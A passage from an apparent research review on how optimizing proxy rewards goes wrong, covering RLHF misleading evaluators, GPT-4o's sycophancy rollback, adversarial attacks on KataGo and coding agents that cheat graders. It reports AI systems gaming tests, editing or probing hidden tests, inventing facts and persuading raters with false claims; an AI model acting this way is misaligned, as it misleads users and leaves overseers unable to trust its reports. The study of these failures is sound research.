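The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. The models had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two learned reward models. One predicted people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other predicted users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that the students checked programs with only two or three simple tests. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between different students'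 verdicts (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

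Actual correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators of the trained model did worse than chance.

If correctness stayed the same, practically all of the net gain in approval in the programming task came from wrong programs. The approval rate and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, 14.3 and 14.4 points. Approving one more wrong program raises both rates, while approving one more right program raises the approval rate but lowers the error rate.

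The models' answers were harder to check after training. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes started in favor of one option and ended in favor of the other. Afterwards they were consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. The programs became less modular and harder to follow, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. One program from the trained model passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but evaluators could easily tell it was wrong. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

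As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Correctness then improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

The reading experiment had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models were given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut the passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. As a result, the model could not learn to answer most questions correctly, though it could still learn to argue persuasively.

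Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the difference in accuracy.

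According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation and that the flaws in the reward model were part of the design. This is partly fair because raters often judge answers they can't fully check. But a competent developer would not train a model on questions it had no means of answering. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

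The measurements of human error remain valid because the evaluators did see the passages. They show how badly approval can fail when a model cannot succeed honestly, but they are weak evidence about ordinary training, where a model can often raise its approval by giving better answers. The programming results are less compromised, although the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. The programming reward also used only two tests, so it was not a rich proxy.

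### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how memory and more recent data were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users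 sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI made this diagnosis after the event, so nobody can say how much of the shift came from the buttons.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the users in the trial had responded well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

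The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A gold reward based on users' approval would not have detected this failure, because the users in the trial approved of the model. Their immediate reactions differed from their longer-term interests. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The case also suggests that more data about people does not always make a proxy safer. The thumbs-up data came from real users and contained useful information, but adding it reduced the weight of other signals that had limited the model's sycophancy.

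Skeptics can point out that OpenAI noticed the problem within three days and withdrew the update completely, giving users back a model they had found useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about frequent updates to a proxy depends on this kind of correction. If a company can always restore last week's model, a drop in quality lasts only a few days.

But every check before the release either missed the problem or was outweighed by a more favourable metric. OpenAI found it only by releasing the model to the public, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement as copied by Longterm Wiki. If one user in 100,000 received dangerous encouragement, that would be 5,000 people, and restoring the old model would not undo anything they had already done on the new one's advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied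 affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

The change was also sudden and easy to notice. If the model had become equally sycophantic over a year, users would have had no clearly different recent version to compare it with. The episode is good evidence that companies can recover from conspicuous failures, but it doesn't show that they would notice gradual ones. OpenAI responded by relying less on approval. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

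### Damage that an average can hide

GPT-4o passed its tests partly because none of them measured what had gone wrong. In October 2026, Wang, Du and colleagues produced a similar situation in a controlled experiment, described in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. In economics, "rent" is income that someone obtains without creating anything of value. They use the word for proxy reward that the gold reward does not match.

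They trained two small policies, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, against two proxy reward models built from the same two families. The proxies were equally accurate, with each predicting 79.8% of held-out comparisons. The gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models, so no people took part, but independent language model judges agreed with it on about 86% of pairs. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the share of the proxy gain that counts as rent is

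1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward).

If the proxy rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, for example, 40% of the proxy's gain is unmatched. After 600 training steps, the unmatched share was 41% or 43% for the Qwen policy, depending on the proxy, and 61% or 66% for the Llama policy. Gold reward rose and then levelled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. In one run, the unmatched share was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600, so most of the unmatched gain came after step 50.

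The result was a plateau when measured by the average. Better proxies also reduced the problem. When the researchers used best-of-64 instead of training, the average share fell from 42% with proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

The results were different when they tested the policies on facts. They asked ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". A model responding honestly would say it can't verify the invented items.

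| Policy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
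| Llama, trained on the Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained on the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training, so the training made an existing problem somewhat worse. The Llama proxy did more damage to ordinary usefulness. Policies trained on it invented details much less often, but they usually explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one, and the Llama policy's accuracy on factual questions fell from 35% to 2%.

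Both patterns follow from what the proxies rewarded, and neither proxy could check facts. On the untrained models' answers, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than an honest admission of uncertainty. The Llama proxy rewarded signs of diligence, such as lists of resources.

Average gold reward could stay flat because the ordinary test prompts rarely asked about things that don't exist. The gold models did penalize invented answers, scoring them about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations below honest uncertainty among the untrained models' answers. But if 2 questions in 100 were of this kind and the answers to them got worse by 3 standard deviations, an improvement of about 0.06 standard deviations on the other 98 would cancel the loss. Nobody would notice that improvement, but a person who relied on an invented law could be seriously harmed.

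The experiment also tested for sycophancy by having the user suggest a wrong answer. The gold reward was much lower for responses that accepted the suggestion, but the proxies scored them about the same as other responses. Sycophancy didn't increase much under any of the proxies, apparently because it earned no extra reward. Wang and colleagues conjecture that it would grow if a proxy rewarded agreement, and OpenAI's account of the thumbs-up data is consistent with this.

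### What audits changed

Wang and colleagues then used the gold reward while training the Qwen policy on the Qwen proxy. They audited a random share of the answers and scored the rest with the proxy as usual. Each audited answer received its gold score minus a penalty proportional to any rent above a tolerance. They adjusted the size of the penalty so that the audit rate times the penalty stayed the same. Because training now used the gold reward, they measured success by how often two independent language model judges preferred the final policy's answers to the untrained model's.

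| Answers audited | Relative size of fine | Wins against untrained model | Share of proxy gain that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% at random | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% at random | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% at random | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 8% chosen by a rule | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| All | None | 75.7% | Below zero |

Rare audits with large penalties barely improved the answers, while frequent audits with small penalties closed about half the gap between training without audits and training on the gold reward throughout. When penalties are rare and very large, a few answers dominate an update, which makes training erratic. Two common remedies did worse than no audits. Penalizing length lowered the win rate to 60.4%, and using the lower of two proxies' scores reduced it to 61.4%.

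The rule in the table audited an answer whenever the main proxy scored it much higher than the other family's proxy did. This gave the highest win rate of any partial audit, but a policy can learn to stay just below such a threshold. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below it, but the difference from a run with random audits was inconclusive.

Audits on this scale would be expensive with human experts. Each run generated about 307,000 answers, so auditing 5% of them takes more than 15,000 careful judgments for a very small model. The researchers also tested only the unaudited policies on nonexistent laws and studies, so the win rates don't show whether audits reduced the inventions.

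### Persuading the judge

Careful human judgment is supposed to be more reliable than a learned proxy and to serve as a check on it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (June 2026) reported evidence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that capable models can move human judgments more than skilled people can. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again.

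The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition. They prepared for about eight hours, chose the issues and competed for cash prizes. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

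The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across groups of human and AI persuaders. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

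A model trained on human approval gets more reward for whatever makes people agree. If raters favor answers with more claims and can't tell which claims are false, training can raise approval by adding claims without improving accuracy. As models get stronger, their ability to persuade may also improve faster than raters' ability to resist persuasion. Approval could then become a less reliable proxy even if the same raters work just as carefully.

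Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment does not show that training on approval produces this result, because they instructed the models to persuade and the listeners were not trying to check facts. Forming an opinion about policy also differs from judging whether a program works. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had money at stake and were still misled, but that experiment had the flaws described above. Together, the two studies make the risk plausible but do not establish how large it is in ordinary training.

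The AI systems' persuasive effect also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months. That is reassuring about public opinion, but it offers little protection in training, because raters record their verdicts right away.

### Judges with more information or help

Better conditions for the judge can reduce these problems. In the persuasion study, the AI systems' advantage over people was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. When the researchers limited an AI system to a human writer's speed and about 50 words per message, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The repeated reading experiment suggests a larger benefit from information, since accuracy reached 72% once both the reward model and the policy could see the passage.

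Other researchers have a critic help the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without an answer key. In the ordinary set-up, the judge read only the solution. In the debate set-up, the model being trained also acted as the critic and argued that the solution was wrong before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the model earned a reward of 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic.

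Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less reliable and the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the answer key. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the 2-point gain because a company without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The solver exploited a weaker judge faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic compensated for this.

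Some of the delay may reflect slower training, because debate training used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak, though.

The assistant can also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, including those with correct solutions, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining some objections properly. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

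The judge in both experiments was a language model, and the evidence with human judges is mixed. Kenton and colleagues report that short debates between people did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy in studies by Parrish and colleagues in 2022. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues had better results in 2024 when the debaters had information the judge lacked. None of these earlier studies tested whether a person's judgment stays reliable while a model trains against it for thousands of steps.

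## Go programs: a learned evaluation under search and under attack

Programs that play the board game Go choose moves by searching for positions that a neural network rates highly. The network's rating is a learned proxy for winning, and optimizing it produces play far beyond any human's. But in 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat one of the best Go programs in 97% of games, even though the opponent lost to amateurs.

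### How a Go program uses its estimate

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program uses both to build a tree of possible continuations. On each *visit*, it follows a promising line to a new position, gets the network's estimate for that position and updates the estimates of the positions that led to it.

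More search makes KataGo stronger. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the 2022 network played about as well as a top-100 European player without any search. A comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* cites their estimates that KataGo overtook the best human at about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its rating was at least 500 Elo points higher than the best human's, which means an expected win rate of about 95%.

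An imperfect estimate can support this much search because self-play corrects it. If the network overrates a position, KataGo's search steers towards it. Looking further ahead often exposes the mistake. If it doesn't, the game continues to the end, where the rules determine the winner, and the network learns to predict that result. It also learns to propose the moves that the search preferred. Training therefore tends to remove the errors that KataGo's own search would otherwise exploit.

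The same process can find good moves that people would have rejected. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016, contrary to centuries of conventional wisdom. It argues that the optimization behind such discoveries also produces solutions that exploit a badly defined reward.

### An opponent trained against one program

Wang and colleagues trained an *adversary* by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It began by playing randomly against an early version of KataGo that did no search. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or allowed KataGo more search.

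The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Once KataGo had a simple rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious flaw. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99% for most of the game and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

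Training this *cyclic attack* took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attack won every game against KataGo without search, and 97% of games at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It won 41 of 50 games at a million visits and 36 of 50 at 10 million. Search on that scale takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won most games when KataGo searched 2,400 times as much.

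People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer assistance. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

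Beating KataGo through ordinary good play is much harder. In July 2026, world number one Shin Jin-seo beat a newer version 2–1, but he had a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have considered even one win a success. Shin had put his chances at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026).

### Why self-play missed the flaw

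In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimates that large rings that are still open to capture occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. In professional tournaments, a notable case occurs only every few years. Even if KataGo misjudged every such ring, it would lose at most one ordinary game in 1,000 because of the flaw. But an opponent that could create these rings won 97% of its games against KataGo.

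Wu also suggests how the error arises. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between nearby points on the board. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing subtotals from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the subtotals can keep going round, so the network might count eight or twelve liberties when there are only four. Counting correctly requires a more complicated procedure, which the network is unlikely to learn from so few examples.

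Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right. As evidence, he noted that KataGo's error disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Without further training, the adversary also beat two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but an opponent that loses to amateurs should almost never beat such programs.

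### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack already under way. By May 2023, KataGo without search beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to the *Adversarial policies in Go* project website. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against this version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, still capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

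Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table includes the original attack for comparison.

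| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
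| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Nine rounds of training gave the program substantial protection against new attacks. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained adversary won 4% of games, while the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program. But the last adversary in the series still won 42% at a much higher visit count, using about a quarter of the compute that had gone into the defended program.

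The transformer result counts against the idea that convolution alone causes the flaw. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. Wu's explanation based on rare data is compatible with this, even if his account of liberty counting is wrong or incomplete.

Each repair generalized poorly. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that rings vary in many ways, including their size, whether the group inside is alive or dead, and how many liberties each group has. An adversary finds one or two weak cases and exploits them, so training against it doesn't fix the others. The variants that Tseng and colleagues found look much alike to a human player, who would find them about equally easy to defend against.

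The gift attack led KataGo to give away two stones to set up a recapture that was forbidden by a rule against repeating an earlier board position. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the repetition rule. The rule hardly ever matters, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. Detecting the mistake required looking only two or three moves ahead, which is why more search fixed this weakness more easily than the one behind the cyclic attack.

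KataGo also takes time to learn about rings. According to a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, the network first improves on positions shortly before the capture. The correction then has to spread backwards, over successive networks, to the earlier positions where KataGo could still avoid the danger.

More recent changes may help, but there is little direct evidence that they do. An April 2025 entry on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page still describes Go networks as generally weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races. The release notes in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an optional feature, added in October 2025, that reuses what a search found about a blind spot when the user steps back to an earlier position. KataGo also gained transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for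 everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights but gives no test against cyclic attacks. The earlier transformer lost to such an attack, so the new design alone is not a good reason to expect immunity.

### Searching with a proxy and searching against it

Let v(s) be KataGo's estimated chance of winning from position s, and w(s) its true chance against the opponent it faces. KataGo's search favors moves that lead to positions where v is high, and self-play keeps v close to w in the positions this search usually reaches. A strong opponent can win by good play, which lowers both numbers. A weak opponent has to find positions where v is high and w is low, because KataGo avoids positions where v is low. Training a weak opponent to win therefore steers games toward the positions that KataGo overestimates most.

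So a proxy can be accurate in the positions its own search reaches and still fail in positions an opponent steers it into. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Skeptics can reply that ordinary optimization has no opponent. A company that uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers is searching with the proxy, but nobody is choosing the answers to make it fail. KataGo's history supports this reply. Professionals and enthusiasts used it for about three years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these flaws. Once researchers found a particular attack, training against it took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

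Critics reply that a policy trained against a fixed proxy learns to exploit the proxy's errors, as an opponent would, even if nobody intends it to. The adversary learned to build rings without being programmed to, because it was rewarded for winning, had many attempts, and faced copies of KataGo that did not learn from their losses. RLHF likewise updates a chatbot towards whatever a fixed reward model scores highly, including answers that the reward model overrates. In this respect, RLHF is more like the attack on KataGo than like self-play, where the evaluation keeps learning from the results.

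The comparison is weaker for best-of-n, because the model that writes the answers hasn't trained against the proxy. It is also incomplete for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues started from random weights partly to encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of just becoming a stronger player, whereas a chatbot starts out competent and a KL penalty usually keeps it near its original behaviour. The adversary was also unlikely to beat KataGo by playing better Go, since it had a seventh of KataGo's training compute, while a chatbot can often raise its score by giving better answers, as InstructGPT did. The 97% win rate is therefore a poor forecast of how often RLHF will go wrong, but it is better evidence about what happens when exploiting a proxy is much easier than doing the task well.

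Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that if nobody can solve the problem in Go, similar problems are unlikely to be fixed soon, such as "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. Jailbreaks are a close parallel because the person writing the prompt is also an opponent. The results also fit Turner's view that it is extremely hard to build a grader that withstands every attack.

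Correcting a proxy should be easier in Go than for human values. The rules determine who won, so developers who know about a flaw can generate as many correctly labelled games as their computing budget allows. A chatbot's corrections come from raters, who may share the reward model's mistakes. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a larger and more varied set of attacks, or updating the program while an adversary is still learning to exploit it. In Go, a lost game immediately shows that the estimate was wrong. A company updating a reward model this way would first need someone to notice that a highly rated answer was bad.

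## Capable agents and the graders that score them

A proxy can work well for years and then fail when an optimizer finds a new flaw in it, as KataGo's estimate of its winning chances did. If more capable optimizers find more of a proxy's flaws, the proxy is safe over a smaller range as AI improves. The argument about margins of error predicts this for any fixed proxy, but not how fast the range shrinks, and developers also improve their proxies. Much of the recent evidence comes from *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and *graders*, automatic checks such as unit tests that score the agents' work.

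### Larger agents on flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of this question. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulations: the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues later reused, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. In each simulation, they varied the number of parameters in the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

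As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly at a particular size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks blocked the ramp, as the cars did in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, which raised the average speed but made the average commute longer.

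A developer who tested only the smaller networks and extrapolated the trend would have had no warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network. Every detector they reported did little or no better than guessing on at least one of the five tasks. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have helped much either, since in most cases it was still strongly positive in the policies that had gone wrong.

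The researchers also made agents more capable without making them larger. When they trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying, true reward rose at first and then fell. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but true reward dropped.

For the other four proxies, larger networks did no harm. One of these rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks flew better, got further and scored more on both. (Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the clock ran on.)

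The count of five is also open to dispute. In the glucose task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Many patients would call that an improvement. All nine proxies were simple formulas that the researchers had deliberately made flawed. The results therefore show that capability can turn a harmless flaw into a harmful one, but not how often it does so with a rich proxy.

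In experiments with learned reward models, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a review of how various risks change with model size, lists this as a weak dependence measured at only two sizes. It also cites an experiment in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. The results may differ because a larger chatbot in these experiments could only write different text, while a larger driving agent could carry out a plan that a smaller one never found.

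Canale gives a mathematical reason not to extrapolate from small models. Suppose the effort needed to correct one kind of failure grows as 100√N with model size N, and the effort for another grows as N^1.5. The first kind makes up 99% of the total at N = 1, where the total grows roughly as √N, but the second makes up 99% at N = 10,000, where the total grows faster than N. A curve fitted only to small models would mostly reflect the first kind and so underestimate the effort that large models need. The argument assumes that the efforts add up and that each follows a fixed power law, which may not be true of real systems.

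### Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

When a coding agent fixes a bug, its developers want working software, and the grader runs tests on the result. The agent can usually read files and run commands, so it may be able to edit the tests or find the answer on the machine.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat to pass tests. They altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2 while one test required 3. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On repair tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short programming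 puzzles with one wrong value, it passed 2.9%.

Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected output, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. On the repair tasks, more capable models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Instructions and access made a large difference. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. On the repair tasks, letting agents flag a problem and quit reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. These tasks can't be passed honestly, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. They show what an agent does when it can't succeed, which happens more often as developers set harder tasks.

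Rates also depend heavily on what a benchmark counts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, models exploited the set-up in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0% and succeeded at 88.5% of the tasks. But in *SpecBench* (2026), it was one of three models whose scores rose without a real improvement in roughly 70% to 84% of evaluations on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks about speeding up code. The second measure includes cases where an agent broke no rule but tuned its work too closely to the visible score, a distinction that makes little difference to a user who wanted faster code.

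*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison across generations. The researchers work at Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks. They had language models review 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent had got round the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that this bore on its grade. The table shows the share of passed tasks with at least one violation.

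| Benchmark and developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Anthropic's models also had slightly higher rates in later versions on Terminal-Bench, but those rates amount to between one and three tasks each.

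Most violations on SWE-Bench Pro involved the project's version history, which records every change to the software. In some tasks, that history still included the later change that fixed the bug. Copying that fix repairs the software but defeats the purpose of the test, which is to measure or train the ability to fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

The rise and the fall are both hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues did not equalize the agents' access to version history or the internet, so they don't attribute the fall to better alignment. The newest models may have had fewer opportunities to commit violations. A task also drops out of the comparison if a model fails it, but this explains only a small part of the fall. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67%.

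Fable 5 had violations on 24 of those 36 tasks and Fable 5.1 on 4, so the newer model passed at least 20 tasks with no detected violation where the older one had cheated. By the same calculation, GPT-6 Astra passed at least 63 tasks with no detected violation where GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. Unless the reviewers missed a lot of cheating, many of these tasks had honest solutions that the next generation of models could find.

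### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make it hard to measure how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

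METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how one counts such runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
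|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
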